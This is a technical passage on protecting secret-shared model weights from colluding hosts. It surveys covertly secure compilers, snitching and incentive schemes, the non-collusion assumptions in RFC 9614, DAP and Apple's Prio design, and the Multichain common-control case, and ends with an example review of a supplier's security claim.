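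Suppose a host earns 10 for honest work and 100 for successful cheating. If only the other hosts find out about a failed attempt, the host loses some business and ends up with −50. Honest work then earns more on average if ε exceeds 90/150, or 0.6. If a certificate makes the attempt public and leads to lawsuits, the host might end up with −800, and ε only has to exceed 90/900, or 0.1.

Public verifiability can thus reduce the computation a protocol needs. By the formula for garbled circuits, ℓ = m = 4 gives an ε of about 0.66, which is enough for the first case. In the second case, ℓ = m = 2 is enough because it gives an ε of 0.25, so Host 1 needs to build only half as many circuits.

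The required ε rises quickly if a caught cheater loses little. *Payment Schemes from Limited Information with Applications in Distributed Computing* (2021) analyses covert security with payoffs of 1 for honest participation, u⁺ for successful cheating and 0 for being caught, because the protocol itself imposes no fine. Substituting these payoffs into Asharov and Orlandi's inequality gives ε > 1 − 1/u⁺. If the stolen data are worth 100 times the fee for honest work, ε must exceed 0.99.

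An owner rarely knows these payoffs. In *Honorific Security*, Dai, Jiang and colleagues (2025) describe how to determine ε properly before a run as an open question. The value of a model's weights to a host is especially hard to estimate, because it depends on what competitors release and on whether the host could use the weights without anyone noticing.

Knowing the payoffs would not help against pooling, because a certificate would never trigger the penalty. With a detection probability of zero, the expected payoff of pooling in the example is 100, whether the penalty is −50 or −800 million. Rare false convictions do not change the comparison. Suppose Judgement convicts a host with probability q, and a convicted host pays a fine F. Because q is the same for both, an honest host expects 10 − qF and a pooling host expects 100 − qF, so the advantage of pooling is 90 however large the fine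 is. Penalties can influence the decision only if something outside the protocol's messages triggers them, such as a report by one of the colluders.

### Checking more than two hosts

The certificates described so far come from two-party protocols. Since 2020, several teams have developed compilers, general recipes for turning a semi-honest protocol into a covertly secure one with certificates.

In 2020, Damgård, Orlandi and Simkin presented two compilers for two parties in *Black-Box Transformations from Passive to Covert Security with Public Verifiability*, and sketched an extension to more parties. One compiler handles protocols without private inputs, such as those that prepare Beaver triples. The parties run R copies of the protocol, and each secretly picks fewer than half to inspect, so at least one copy goes uninspected. For each copy it inspects, a party obtains the other party's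 random values and uses them to recompute that party's messages. The deterrence factor is 1/2 − 1/R. The researchers estimate that, at a deterrence factor of 1/3, the compiler would make the preparatory phase of SPDZ about three times faster than the best maliciously secure version.

The other compiler handles private inputs. Each party splits its input among several imaginary parties and acts for all of them. The other party secretly inspects some of them, but too few to reconstruct the input. If it inspects half, ε is 1/2.

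The sketch for more than two parties extends this idea, but its deterrence factor falls as the number of corrupted parties rises. The factor is approximately (1 − c)/c, where c is the corrupted fraction. With ten hosts, the formula behind this approximation gives a detection probability of about 46% if six are corrupt, but only 10% if nine are.

In 2021, Faust, Hazay and colleagues, in *Generic Compiler for Publicly Verifiable Covert Multi-Party Computation*, removed this dependence on the number of hosts. Their compiler works in five steps:

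1. For each of R runs, the hosts commit to seeds, short random numbers from which they will derive all their other random values.
2. They carry out the R runs of the semi-honest protocol.
3. A small maliciously secure computation randomly selects one run to stay secret. It locks the seeds for the other runs, along with the selection, in a time-lock puzzle, which anyone can solve after enough computing but nobody can solve quickly.
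4. The hosts sign the puzzle and the transcripts of all the runs.
5. They reveal the seeds for the R − 1 selected runs, recompute every message, and compare the results with the signed transcripts.

The puzzle keeps a cheating host from escaping detection by quitting early. The host has already signed by the time it learns which runs the others will inspect. If it then refuses to continue, the honest hosts solve the puzzle and obtain the seeds without its help. The puzzle only has to take slightly longer to solve than two rounds of communication, and nobody has to solve it if everyone behaves honestly.

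A cheating host avoids detection only if it cheats in the one run that stays secret, so with R runs the probability of detection is ε = 1 − 1/R. Five runs give an 80% chance of detection, regardless of how many hosts take part, but require about five times as much computation and communication. Each host must also send every message to all the others, which further increases the traffic.

The compiler by Scholl and colleagues also uses time-lock puzzles and achieves the same ε. With R = 3, the preparatory phase takes about three times as long as its semi-honest version, and cheating is detected with probability 2/3. Each host makes its own puzzle outside the joint computation, so that computation is smaller. But in a dispute the judge must solve one puzzle per host, while the construction by Faust and colleagues requires only one puzzle and a quick check of its solution.

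Scholl and colleagues also found a flaw in a covertly secure protocol from 2008. Honest parties could detect that something was wrong, but they would not necessarily agree on who was responsible. Blame is harder to assign with more than two hosts. Suppose host 3 sends host 2 a malformed message, and host 2 honestly uses it to compute its next message to host 1. When host 1 later compares host 2's message with a correct run, host 2 appears to have cheated. A fair judge therefore has to check each host's messages against what that host actually received.

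Hosts that pool their shares pass all these inspections because the recomputed transcripts match the signed ones. In the compiler by Faust and colleagues, Blame then produces no certificate, and Judge rejects any certificate whose transcript matches the recomputed one. Damgård, Orlandi and Simkin's judge also rejects such certificates.

The compilers by Faust and colleagues and by Scholl and colleagues also cover less than the label "publicly verifiable" suggests. The hosts can reveal the seeds only because the inspected runs contain no private inputs. In a complete system, these runs produce the triples or similar material, and a maliciously secure protocol then does the computing. The shares of the weights enter only in this second phase, where detected cheating causes an abort but produces no certificate. Such a service can therefore prove to outsiders only misbehaviour in the preparation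 of random numbers.

| Compiler | Hosts | Corrupted hosts allowed | ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damgård, Orlandi and Simkin, no private inputs | 2 | 1 | 1/2 − 1/R |
| Damgård, Orlandi and Simkin, private inputs | 2 | 1 | Fraction of imaginary parties inspected |
| Damgård, Orlandi and Simkin, sketch | Any number | A fixed fraction c | About (1 − c)/c |
| Faust and colleagues | Any number | All but one | 1 − 1/R |
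| Scholl and colleagues | Any number | As many as the semi-honest protocol allows | 1 − 1/R |

None of these corruption bounds raises k, the number of shares it takes to recover the weights.

More recent work reduces the damage from undetected cheating. Liu, Lai and colleagues (2023) point out that at a deterrence factor of 90%, a cheater still has a 10% chance of going undetected, which can mean a complete loss of privacy and correctness. Their two-party protocol keeps the result correct even then and limits the leak to one bit, with about 10% overhead. This is an improvement against hosts that send wrong messages, but not against hosts that pool their shares.

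### A check that itself assumes non-collusion

Time-lock puzzles take a lot of computation, and the version that Faust and colleagues describe in detail needs a trusted setup. *Efficient Compiler to Covert Security with Public Verifiability for Honest Majority MPC* (Attema, Dunning and colleagues, 2022) replaces the puzzles with publicly verifiable secret sharing, in which anyone can check that the shares are consistent. Their compiler needs no trusted setup, and they report that it uses orders of magnitude less computation and communication at the same deterrence factor.

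In return, more than half of the hosts must be honest. Dunning (2021) states this assumption in *Developing a Multi-Party MPC Compiler with Covert Security and Public Verifiability*, the thesis behind this work. The assumption excludes services with two hosts and allows at most two corrupted hosts out of five.

The assumption matters because the hosts hold shares of the secrets that the puzzle would otherwise protect. Enough colluding hosts could presumably pool those shares early, find out which run the others will not inspect, and cheat in that run without risk of detection. Suppose an owner splits the weights additively among five hosts, so that recovering them takes all five shares. Three colluding hosts could not recover the weights by pooling their shares, but the compiler's guarantee does not cover that many. To trust the check for wrong messages, the owner would have to assume that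 no three hosts collude, although the weights themselves would be safe from any four.

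## Judging schemes that claim to expose collusion

Hosts that pool their shares leave no trace in the protocol's messages, so a scheme that claims to expose them needs evidence from elsewhere. It must drop a premise of the earlier proof, such as that hosts can talk unobserved or that they keep what they learn to themselves. Some designs control every channel between the hosts, and others give colluders proof of the collusion and a reason to hand it in. All of them rely on something that ordinary secure computation doesn't require, and a reviewer can usually find it by asking who would notice the pooling and why they would report it.

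### Controlling how the hosts communicate

Ordinary security definitions let corrupt parties talk to each other freely in both the ideal and real runs. In *Collusion-Free Protocols*, Lepinski, Micali and shelat removed this communication from both. In their ideal run, each player sits in a Faraday cage, an enclosure that blocks radio signals, and can communicate only with the trusted party. A protocol is collusion-free if it gives malicious players no more chance to coordinate than they would have in the cages, though each can still cheat alone.

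This requires strict limits on how the players can communicate. They exchange sealed physical envelopes before the game begins, and after that they communicate only by broadcast, so everyone receives every message. The design also has to prevent players from hiding information in the protocol's ordinary-looking messages.

The main theorem covers only finite games in which everyone sees every move. Lepinski, Micali and shelat show that some endless games, and some with private moves, have no collusion-free protocol over these channels. A hosting service has no fixed last query and its users want to keep their questions private, so the theorem does not cover it.

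Even a service that met all the conditions would leave the hosts free to talk between runs. *Collusion-Free Protocols* acknowledges that no protocol can stop players from planning together beforehand or comparing notes afterwards. In poker this does limited harm, because knowing another player's hand is of little use once the game is over. But a share of the weights is as useful after a query as during it, so the hosts can pool their shares in a single conversation at any time.

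Later designs changed their assumptions about the channels. In *Collusion-Free Multiparty Computation in the Mediated Model*, Alwen, Katz and colleagues explain that under a standard cryptographic assumption no protocol with reasonable privacy can be collusion-free over ordinary channels, so they study protocols in which all communication passes through a mediator. If the mediator is dishonest, only the standard security guarantees remain. *Collusion-Preserving Computation* (Alwen, Katz and colleagues, 2011) defines a stronger property meant to hold even when a protocol runs alongside others, but private links between the parties are an obstacle to this property too. *Collusion-Preserving Computation Without a Mediator* replaces the mediator with authenticated broadcast and trusted hardware tokens from an honest manufacturer, but protects against collusion only as long as no party aborts.

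No mediator controls the private links between hosts in separate companies. An owner could put the machines in sealed rooms, but would then be relying on the rooms and guards rather than the protocol.

### Why signed shares do not expose a colluder

Secret sharing with snitching, a scheme by Dziembowski and colleagues, lets the hosts communicate freely. If hosts recover the secret without permission, at least one of them gets evidence against another. A judge checks the evidence and confiscates the guilty host's deposit. The judge can be a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that holds money and pays it out by fixed rules.

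The paper first considers a simpler scheme, in which the owner signs every share. If host 1 produces host 2's signed share, this is meant to show that host 2 handed it over. Host 2 can avoid this by removing the signature and sending only the number, which is just as useful for recovering the weights. The hosts can also use a second joint computation, as described earlier, and never see each other's shares. The scheme also lets the owner, who knows every share and signature, frame host 2 with host 1's help.

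### Evidence that only a colluder can obtain

The solution by Dziembowski and colleagues relies on hash functions, which turn an input into a short string and are infeasible to reverse. An ordinary processor can compute a million hashes in about a second. A joint computation of the same hashes is far slower, because hash functions lack algebraic structure that colluders could use to speed it up. Dziembowski and colleagues therefore assume that colluders can jointly compute only a limited number of hashes in the time available.

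A simplified version of the scheme works as follows, where H is a hash function, G stretches its input into a long random-looking string, ‖ joins two strings, and ⊕ adds them bit by bit without carrying:

1. The owner draws a random string Xᵢ for each host and a short random number Y, for example one with 20 bits.
2. The owner combines the hosts' strings into X = X₁ ⊕ X₂ ⊕ … ⊕ Xₙ and gives the judge Z = H(X ‖ Y).
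3. Each host receives its own Xᵢ and the encrypted secret, C = G(X ‖ Y) ⊕ S.
4. To recover S, the hosts combine their strings into X and try one value of Y after another until the hash equals Z. They can then compute G(X ‖ Y) and remove it from C.

A 20-bit Y has about a million possible values. If the colluders cannot compute that many hashes jointly, one of them has to search alone, and that host ends up with both X and Y. It can send them to the judge, who can check with a single hash that they produce Z. Since X contains a contribution from every host, all of them must have taken part.

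This version still lets the owner frame the hosts, because the owner knows X and Y from the start. In the full scheme, each host instead chooses its own Xᵢ in secret, and the owner and hosts compute Z jointly, which takes few enough hashes to be practical. Colluders searching jointly might also find the right Y early by luck, so the full scheme uses many puzzles, for example 128. The key to the secret depends on all the answers, but a solution to any one puzzle is enough to convict the colluders.

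Dziembowski and colleagues prove two properties. Punishability means that

Pr[some colluder can prove another's guilt] ≥ Δ − μ(n)

where Δ is the colluders' advantage in telling which of two possible secrets the owner shared, and μ is negligible. Hosts that recover the secret in 30% of cases therefore produce usable evidence in at least about 30% of cases. Unframability means that even if the owner and all the other hosts conspire, they have only a negligible chance of convicting an honest host.

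Punishability guarantees that evidence exists, but not that anyone submits it. An honest host cannot submit the evidence because it never takes part in the search. Planting an informer in one host may also fail, because the colluders could send everything to a single leader, who would then be the only one able to report the others.

This construction needs all n hosts to recover the secret. To let any k of them recover it instead, the owner splits the secret in two layers and sets up puzzles between every pair of hosts. With one layer, each host could unlock its share with a single partner it trusts, and k hosts could then pool the unlocked shares without producing any evidence. The second layer forces hosts that do not trust each other to solve puzzles together, but the number of joint hashes grows with the square of the number of hosts.

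In 2025, Bormet and colleagues presented a strong version of the scheme that stays secure even if colluders who distrust one another can rely on a trusted third party, such as a smart contract of their own. The honest hosts also no longer have to compute hashes jointly, so the designer can choose a hash function that is especially hard to compute jointly.

Traceable secret sharing deals with a different case, in which fewer than k hosts build their shares into a tool that recovers the secret once a buyer adds the missing shares (Dey, Hajra and colleagues, *Towards Public Tracing*, 2026). An investigator needs access to the tool to trace its makers. Goyal, Jain and Partap (2025) show in *Traceable Secret Sharing Revisited* that it is easy to build tools that defeat all earlier tracing guarantees.

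### A race to report

Gong, Kate and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Disincentivize Collusion in Verifiable Secret Sharing* that colluders could get around the slow joint hashing by, for example, renting a cloud service that computes on encrypted data. The paper's own mechanisms rely on enough hosts acting in their own financial interest, but not on any assumption about how hosts collude.

In the first mechanism, the first host to prove that it knows something non-trivial about the secret receives a reward, and all the others pay a penalty. Suppose any three of seven hosts can recover the weights, and three of them consider pooling their shares. Only one can report first, so a host that expects to be slower than its partners has reason to refuse.

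This mechanism works only if at least two hosts in every group of three care about the penalty. If two do not, the third can pool with them, report first and collect the reward. The other four hosts then pay a penalty although they did nothing, because any three of the seven could have recovered the weights and the mechanism cannot identify which three did.

The second mechanism avoids this by restricting which groups can recover the secret. With seven hosts, the owner could allow only these groups:

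{1, 2, 3}, {1, 4, 5}, {1, 6, 7}, {2, 4, 6}, {2, 5, 7}, {3, 4, 7}, {3, 5, 6}

Any two hosts belong to exactly one group. If hosts 2 and 4 report, the third colluder must be host 6, which pays the penalty while the other two receive rewards. Other rules cover several groups colluding at about the same time. Gong and colleagues call such arrangements trackable and prove that no other kind can fully protect innocent hosts.

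| With seven hosts and groups of three | First mechanism, any three hosts | Second mechanism, only the groups above |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious hosts it can tolerate and still deter pooling | 1 | 0 |
| Malicious hosts it can tolerate without loss to innocent hosts | 1 | 2 |
| Innocent hosts that may pay if two hosts are malicious | Up to 4 | 0 |
| Absent hosts needed to block recovery of the secret | 5 | 3 |

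The second mechanism is thus fairer to innocent hosts, but in this example its guarantee of deterring pooling fails if a single host is malicious. It also takes more storage. The simplest setup splits the weights separately for each group. Every host belongs to three groups, so it would store three shares, or 168 GB instead of 56 GB for a 7-billion-parameter model.

### Colluders who punish informers

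Hosts that know the rules for reporting can write a second smart contract to counter them. Kelkar, Ganesh and colleagues (2025) call this smart collusion in *Breaking Omertà*. Before pooling their shares, the hosts pay deposits into this contract, which can destroy the money if anyone reports.

Suppose an owner splits the weights additively among five hosts, and each would gain $10 million from pooling. The owner requires an $11 million deposit from each. If exactly one host reports, it receives all five deposits. If several report, all five hosts lose their deposits and nobody gets a reward.

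Without a second contract, this deters pooling. If everyone else stays silent, a host that reports receives $55 million and loses its own $11 million, for a net gain of $44 million, so silence is unstable. But once anyone reports, at least one other host has gained $10 million and lost $11 million, leaving it $1 million worse off than if it had stayed honest.

The colluders can deter reporting by each placing $44 million in the second contract, which destroys the deposits if anyone reports. An informer would then gain $44 million from the owner's scheme but lose the same amount from the colluders' contract. Kelkar and colleagues prove that a large enough retaliation deposit defeats any reporting scheme of this kind, even if reports are anonymous and identify every colluder.

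The colluders can do this more cheaply by arranging the report themselves. Host 1 reports, collects the $55 million and pays each of the others $1 million, so they break even. Host 1 ends up with about $50 million, including its gain from pooling. A deposit of only $4 million in the second contract is enough to hold Host 1 to the agreement. The owner learns of the pooling, but the penalties only move money among the colluders.

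If the owner requires a deposit from each host that exceeds the host's gain by γ, the best scheme by Kelkar and colleagues withstands retaliation deposits of up to about (k − 1)γ. With k = 1,000, an extra $1,000 per host is enough to withstand a retaliation deposit of about $1 million. But model-hosting services have far fewer hosts. To withstand a retaliation deposit of $50 million in the example, the owner would need a deposit of about $22.5 million from each host with k = 5, and $60 million with k = 2, the threshold in replicated sharing.

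These figures also require an estimate of what each host would gain by pooling. If the deposit is smaller than that gain, the hosts can pool their shares, lose the deposit and still profit.

### One entity behind several hosts

The scheme by Dziembowski and colleagues cannot protect against a single entity that controls k hosts, because that entity has no accomplice to report it. Their proof divides the colluders into groups whose members trust each other completely, and requires each group to have fewer than k hosts.

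Suppose k = 3, and hosts 1 and 2 belong to the same parent company. The parent needs host 3 to recover the weights, and either the parent or host 3 then obtains evidence against the other. If the parent buys host 3, the evidence is worthless because only the party it incriminates has it. The strong version by Bormet and colleagues has the same limit, since it requires that no large coalition of mutually trusting parties exists.

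Separate ownership does not rule this out. Three independent firms may rent machines from the same cloud provider or employ the same contractor to administer them, and that provider or contractor could then copy all three shares. An intruder who breaks into all three hosts could also copy them.

Firms can also trust each other without a common owner. *A Note Comparing Three Incentive Designs Against Privacy-Targeted Collusion* (Gong, 2025) describes strong coalitions, whose members never harm one another. The race mechanisms can only limit the size of such a coalition, and only if the secret loses value as more parties learn it. Model weights only partly meet this condition. A host that wants to sell access to a stolen model benefits from having few competitors, but one that wants to study the model privately may not care who else has it.

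### Whether these schemes suit model weights

Dziembowski and colleagues designed their scheme for secrets with a release date, such as sealed bids, votes and embargoed documents. Once the hosts have lawfully recovered the secret, evidence that someone recovered it is meaningless. Weights normally have no release date, and the hosts use them for every query.

The long lifetime of the weights is a bigger obstacle than their size, because the puzzles protect a short key that can encrypt a very large file. Suppose colluders can jointly compute 100 hashes per second. They could compute 8.6 million during a one-day auction, but almost 16 billion over the five years that weights might need protection. Lawful recovery has to take at least eight times as many ordinary hashes, or about 69 million for the auction and 126 billion for the weights. At ten million hashes per second, recovery would take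 about seven seconds for the auction and three and a half hours for the weights. The owner would also have to predict how much faster joint hashing will become over the five years.

The snitching scheme is harder to apply to weights in constant use. Running a secret-shared model is a joint computation that extracts information from the weights without reconstructing them, and the scheme is designed to make such computations impractical, so the hosts could not answer queries using shares protected this way. If the owner also gave them ordinary shares for answering queries, they could pool those and ignore the puzzles. The scheme would be more useful for an encrypted backup that the hosts do not need for answering queries.

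A suitable scheme would let the hosts compute the model's answers but would produce evidence if they computed anything else from the weights. Kelkar and colleagues' general model allows for a list of permitted functions. They point to a decryption scheme in which colluders obtain evidence only if they decrypt something illegally, but they have no general method for building such schemes.

The race mechanisms avoid this difficulty because they accept knowledge of the secret as evidence, no matter how the hosts use their shares. But people can know a model's weights without any pooling. The owner's engineers may have a copy, and so may a thief who broke into the owner's systems. Unless the rules prevent it, an owner working with one host could use its knowledge of the weights to trigger penalties against the other hosts.

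Hosts might also keep the weights secret-shared and sell unrecorded answers. Kelkar and colleagues study services that must log every query and show how a client can prove it received an answer to an unlogged query. This works against a service that runs indefinitely, because the hosts' deposits can stay locked up for as long as it runs. To keep a client silent, the hosts would have to lock up the client's money for as long, which would probably cost the client more than the secret answers are worth.

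However, this method cannot work if the log reveals nothing about the queries, as would be the case for a hosted model that keeps users' questions secret. The method also requires answers that prove their own origin, as a digital signature does. A language model's answer is ordinary text without such proof, and the hosts could withhold any proof supplied separately.

The penalty itself depends on how long the stolen weights remain valuable. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *When One Leak Pays Forever*, calculate how large it has to be if one leak pays off repeatedly. Their main example is a group that holds a key to encrypted blockchain transactions. If a leak in period t lets the colluders profit in a set of periods R(t), they are deterred only if, for every t,

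penalty ≥ Σ δʳ⁻ᵗ · vᵣ

The sum runs over the periods r in R(t), vᵣ is the colluders' profit in period r, and δ discounts later profits. If stolen weights are worth $1 million a month to the coalition for 36 months, and δ = 1, the penalty has to be at least $36 million. If the smallest possible coalition splits this equally, each host pays $12 million when k = 3 and $6 million when k = 6.

Lin and colleagues recommend changing keys frequently, so that each leak exposes only a short period. For weights, the equivalent is to replace the model. Splitting the same weights afresh does not make already recovered weights less valuable to colluders, but it prevents them from combining leftover old shares with new ones to recover the weights. In the earlier example, host 1's old share of 42 was 59. If the owner changes the slope from 17 to 30, host 2's new share is 42 + 60, or 1 modulo 101. Combining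 the two shares gives 2 × 59 − 1, or 16 modulo 101, instead of 42.

The calculation also assumes that the leak becomes public, but pooling does not by itself make it public. If colluders face the penalty only with some probability, Lin and colleagues multiply the fine by that probability. With a one-in-ten chance that someone reports the pooling, the fine in the example would have to be $360 million.

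## Wording the non-collusion requirement for a deployment

A model owner who cannot make colluding hosts expose one another has to rely on contracts, separate ownership or technical barriers to prevent collusion. Internet engineers have the same problem when they split users' data between servers, and some have documented how they handle it.

### Splitting who from what

The Internet Architecture Board published *Partitioning as an Architecture for Privacy* (RFC 9614), by Kühlewind, Pauly and Wood, in 2024 as an informational document, not a standard. It describes systems that separate who a user is from what the user does. In Oblivious HTTP, for example, a relay knows who sent a request but cannot read it, while a gateway can read the request but does not know who sent it. If the relay and gateway collude, they can match senders to requests just by watching the traffic.

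Under the heading "Violations by Collusion", Kühlewind and colleagues call non-collusion a fundamental requirement and say that no technical protocol measure can currently guarantee it. They also point out that if two companies both pass data to others, someone else may combine it, even if the two companies never deal with each other directly. They suggest contracts that forbid logging or sharing data, audits to check compliance, protocol rules that make sharing harder, and splitting the data among more parties.

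A contract of this kind is harder to apply to model weights. A relay can avoid keeping logs, but a host has to keep its share for as long as it answers queries. The contract would have to forbid the host from copying its share to any machine not named in the contract, and an auditor might find no trace of a copy even if the host had made one.

Adding parties helps only if k rises too. Kühlewind and colleagues warn that more partitions can require users to trust more parties not to collude. With k = 2, three hosts form three pairs that could recover the weights, and five hosts form ten. If an owner estimates a 1% chance per year that any given pair pools its shares, the yearly chance that at least one pair does so is up to 3% with three hosts and up to 10% with five.

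In Li and Zhang's decision-tree protocol, the two servers never send each other messages. Li and Zhang chose this design for speed over long distances, but it could also make pooling harder, because an owner could forbid all traffic between the two machines and investigate any that appears. The hosts' staff could still exchange copies of their shares by some other route.

### Two aggregators

The Distributed Aggregation Protocol (DAP) is more like hosting weights in shares because it uses secret sharing. Each user's device splits a measurement into two shares and sends one to each of two servers, called aggregators, which compute totals without seeing any individual measurement. The newest version is a draft dated 21 October 2026, which the protocol's working group intends to make an internet standard.

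According to *Distributed Aggregation Protocol for Privacy Preserving Measurement* (Geoghegan, Patton and colleagues, 2026), an attacker who controls one aggregator, some of the users and the party that collects the results learns nothing about the other users' measurements beyond the total. But the two aggregators can defeat this protection by pooling their unencrypted shares, "purposefully or accidentally". The draft guarantees privacy only if at least one aggregator "honestly follows the protocol".

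For secrecy, k is 2 and t is 1. The bound for correctness is lower because either aggregator can change the total by any amount, so the result is reliable only if both are honest. A supplier that quotes a single value of t may therefore be describing only one of its guarantees.

The phrase "honestly follows the protocol" would be risky in a contract for model weights. A host that emails its share to another host can still send every protocol message as prescribed and might argue that it followed the protocol. The contract should explicitly forbid the host from disclosing its share.

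Geoghegan and colleagues also advise against common dependencies that would let a single vendor reassemble the data. If both aggregators kept unencrypted shares with the same cloud storage service, that service could combine them even if the aggregators never colluded. This is only advice, because the draft writes its formal requirements in capitals, as MUST or SHOULD, and uses a lower-case "should" here.

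DAP leaves the choice of aggregators to each deployment, but it ensures that all participants have the same view of a task's essential settings and can refuse to take part. A device could show these settings to its user, who could then decide whether to trust the aggregators.

### Extra protection in a design from Apple

Prio, an earlier system on which DAP-style services build, also splits each device's data between servers. Researchers at Apple extended it with device authentication, random sampling and a network that hides who sent each report. Talwar, McMillan and colleagues (2023), in *Samplable Anonymous Aggregation for Private Federated Data Analysis*, prove its privacy against an attacker who controls at most one of the two servers and a limited number of devices. They then propose several measures to make these assumptions harder to violate:

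- A public log lists each task's settings and information about the servers, so every device sees the same version and outsiders can inspect it.
- The servers check how fast reports arrive. They could, for instance, reject a batch that arrives at more than twice the expected rate, which may indicate fake devices.
- The servers keep few logs and nothing beyond the current collection, so an intruder would have to break into both at about the same time.
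- The servers regularly add up the reports they have received and discard the individual shares.

Some privacy remains even if an attacker compromises both servers, because each device can add random noise to its data before splitting it. In one example with 10,000 reports per batch, adding or removing one person's data changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most about 1.8, apart from an allowance of one in ten billion. Noise cannot protect model weights this way, because enough to hide them would ruin the model, so hosts that pool k shares can recover the weights in full.

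Hosts can't discard their shares of the weights early, because they need them for the next query. The closest equivalent is to periodically split the weights into new shares, which hinders intruders but not hosts that secretly keep their old shares.

Talwar and colleagues write that using two servers avoids a single point of vulnerability and makes a breach easier to detect, even if different parts of one organisation run them. They consider it significantly stronger to have separate organisations run the servers. An earlier Prio-based system for pandemic data used separate organisations and handled over 22 billion contributions from devices in a little over a year. Talwar and colleagues leave other ways of ensuring non-collusion to future work.

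The three documents rely on different combinations of safeguards:

| Document | Contract | Separate ownership | Technical measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| RFC 9614 (Kühlewind and colleagues) | Bans on logging and sharing, with audits | Different parties see the user's identity and data | Rules that make sharing harder, more partitions |
| DAP draft (Geoghegan and colleagues) | None specified | At least one honest aggregator, no vendor common to both | Shared view of the task's settings |
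| Apple design (Talwar and colleagues) | None specified | Recommended, but one organisation may run both servers | Public log, little logging, early deletion of shares |

None of the technical measures stops two operators who have decided to share what they hold.

### Twenty-one nodes under one account

Hosts that look separate may turn out to be under common control. Multichain ran a bridge that let users lock cryptocurrency on one blockchain and receive tokens of equal value on another. Anyone with the bridge's private keys could move the locked assets, so Multichain used secure multi-party computation to divide control of them. LlamaRisk's risk review, *Cross-Chain Gauges & Ecosystem Assessment*, described a trusted set of external validators with 21 nodes, each managing part of the private key. According to Fantom Foundation, a customer that later sued, Multichain promised in its user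 agreement that the nodes were "incapable of one-person control".

On 21 May 2023, Chinese police detained Multichain's chief executive, Zhaojun. His colleagues contacted the node operators and learned that their access keys to the servers no longer worked. Multichain admitted in a statement that July that all these servers ran under Zhaojun's personal cloud account and that no one else on the team could log in. Crowdfund Insider's *Multichain Halts Operations as CEO Zhaojun’s Sister Now Detained by Chinese Authorities* (2023) quotes the statement, and The Block's *Multichain ceases operations as CEO's sister is detained in China* gives the same account.

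On 7 July, someone moved over $127 million out of the bridge, according to the Singapore High Court's judgment in *Fantom Foundation Ltd v Multichain Foundation Ltd and another* (2024). It remains unclear who did it. Blockworks' *Multichain* attributes the withdrawals to Zhaojun and his sister. The Block reports a login from the Chinese city of Kunming on 7 July, and says the sister moved another $220 million into wallets under her control two days later. Multichain did not take part in the case, so the judgment relies mainly on Fantom's account and makes no finding on these allegations. Multichain itself disclosed the common control, however, so that fact does not depend on Fantom's account.

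An arrest revealed the common control, which the protocol's messages would not have shown. A customer might have discovered it earlier by asking each node operator who could lock that operator out of its own server. The promise in the user agreement gave Fantom grounds to sue, but only after the loss. In July 2024, the court awarded Fantom $58,620.55 for the deposits it had lost on the bridge. By Fantom's account, the breach had left Multichain without significant assets.

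### Reviewing a supplier's claim

Suppose a supplier offers to run an owner's model on three hosts with 2-of-3 sharing, and advertises "malicious security with public verifiability". A reviewer can start by working out k and t. Any two shares recover the weights, so k is 2. The protocol can therefore keep the weights secret from at most one corrupted host, so t is 1. If the supplier says its protocol tolerates two corrupted hosts, that guarantee cannot include keeping the weights secret.

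"Public verifiability" could mean that anyone can check the answers, or that the hosts obtain a certificate when one of them cheats. Suppose the supplier confirms that it means certificates, and that they cover every message in a query. The reviewer can then list what the claim covers:

| Event | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| One host studies its own share | Yes | One share reveals nothing about the weights |
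| One host alters its share | Yes | The authentication codes no longer match, and the run stops |
| One host sends false values to produce a wrong result | Yes | The same check stops the run, and a certificate names the host |
| One host switches off | Not necessarily | Two shares still recover the weights, but the protocol may need all three hosts |
| Two hosts pool their shares | No | Two shares are enough, and every message is correct |
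| An outsider copies the shares of two hosts | No | The protocol cannot detect the copying, and the hosts may not know of it |

The last two events depend on how independent the hosts are. The reviewer therefore asks who could read each share, and receives these answers:

| Who has access | Host 1 | Host 2 | Host 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Supplier | Firm B | Firm C |
| Holder of the cloud account | Supplier | Firm B | Supplier |
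| Cloud provider | Provider X | Provider Y | Provider Z |
| Unencrypted backups | Provider X | Provider X | None |

Three firms operate the hosts, but the supplier can reach the shares of hosts 1 and 3 because it holds the cloud account for both. Multichain had this arrangement. Provider X has the shares of hosts 1 and 2, one of them only as a backup. Either the supplier or Provider X could recover the weights on its own.

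To fix this, Firm C has to take over the account for host 3, and Firm B has to move its backup to Provider Y. Then no name appears under more than one host. Both changes must happen before the owner hands out any shares, because otherwise the supplier or Provider X could keep copies from the earlier arrangement. The reviewer should also ask about parent companies and outside administrators.

The table may also need columns for the supplier and for any dealer that supplies random numbers for multiplications. If the supplier splits the weights for the owner, it sees the whole model before any host receives a share, so the owner should do the splitting. A dealer needs a column because it could collude with a host.

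Finally, someone has to vouch for the hosts' independence. The supplier is a poor choice because it runs one of the hosts. An outside auditor can check company registers, cloud accounts, access rights and backups. The auditor can confirm who had access on the day of the check, but not that the hosts have never exchanged copies of their shares.

### The rewritten claim

After the two changes, the supplier could replace "malicious security with public verifiability" with this:

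> The Supplier, Firm B and Firm C each run one host, which stores one share of the weights. Any two shares can be used to recover the weights (k = 2). The protocol keeps the weights secret from any one host, even if that host breaks the protocol's rules (t = 1). If one host sends false values, the user receives either a correct answer or none, and the owner receives a certificate that names the host. These guarantees do not apply if two hosts are corrupt. The protocol does not prevent or detect hosts pooling their shares. The weights stay secret only if nobody obtains two shares and no two hosts use their shares together for anything except answering authorised queries. Each firm has agreed in a contract with the owner not to disclose its share or accept another host's share. Auditor D checked the firms' ownership, cloud accounts, administrators and backups on 2 November 2026, found no person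 or company with access to two shares, and will repeat the check every six months. Auditor D does not vouch that the hosts have never pooled their shares.

The third paragraph is broader than a promise that the hosts "do not share data", because it also bars them from running the model for themselves in a second joint computation. The ban on accepting shares matters because, with k = 2, Firm B can recover the weights if Firm C sends its share, even if Firm B discloses nothing.

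The claim can also become false after the owner has accepted it. If Firm B buys Firm C, one company controls two shares, and splitting the weights again among the same three hosts would not help. The contract should require notice before any change in a host's ownership, early enough for the owner to move a share to a new host. The owner would then split the weights again and rely on the remaining hosts to delete their old shares, because any of those could still be combined with the departing host's share.

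If the supplier adds a snitching scheme, which gives colluders evidence against one another, the claim should also state who can report the pooling and how much each host would lose. If the supplier instead offers additive sharing with a protocol proven secure against two corrupted hosts, the claim should state that k is 3 and t is 2. The owner then need only assume that at least one of the three firms keeps its share private.
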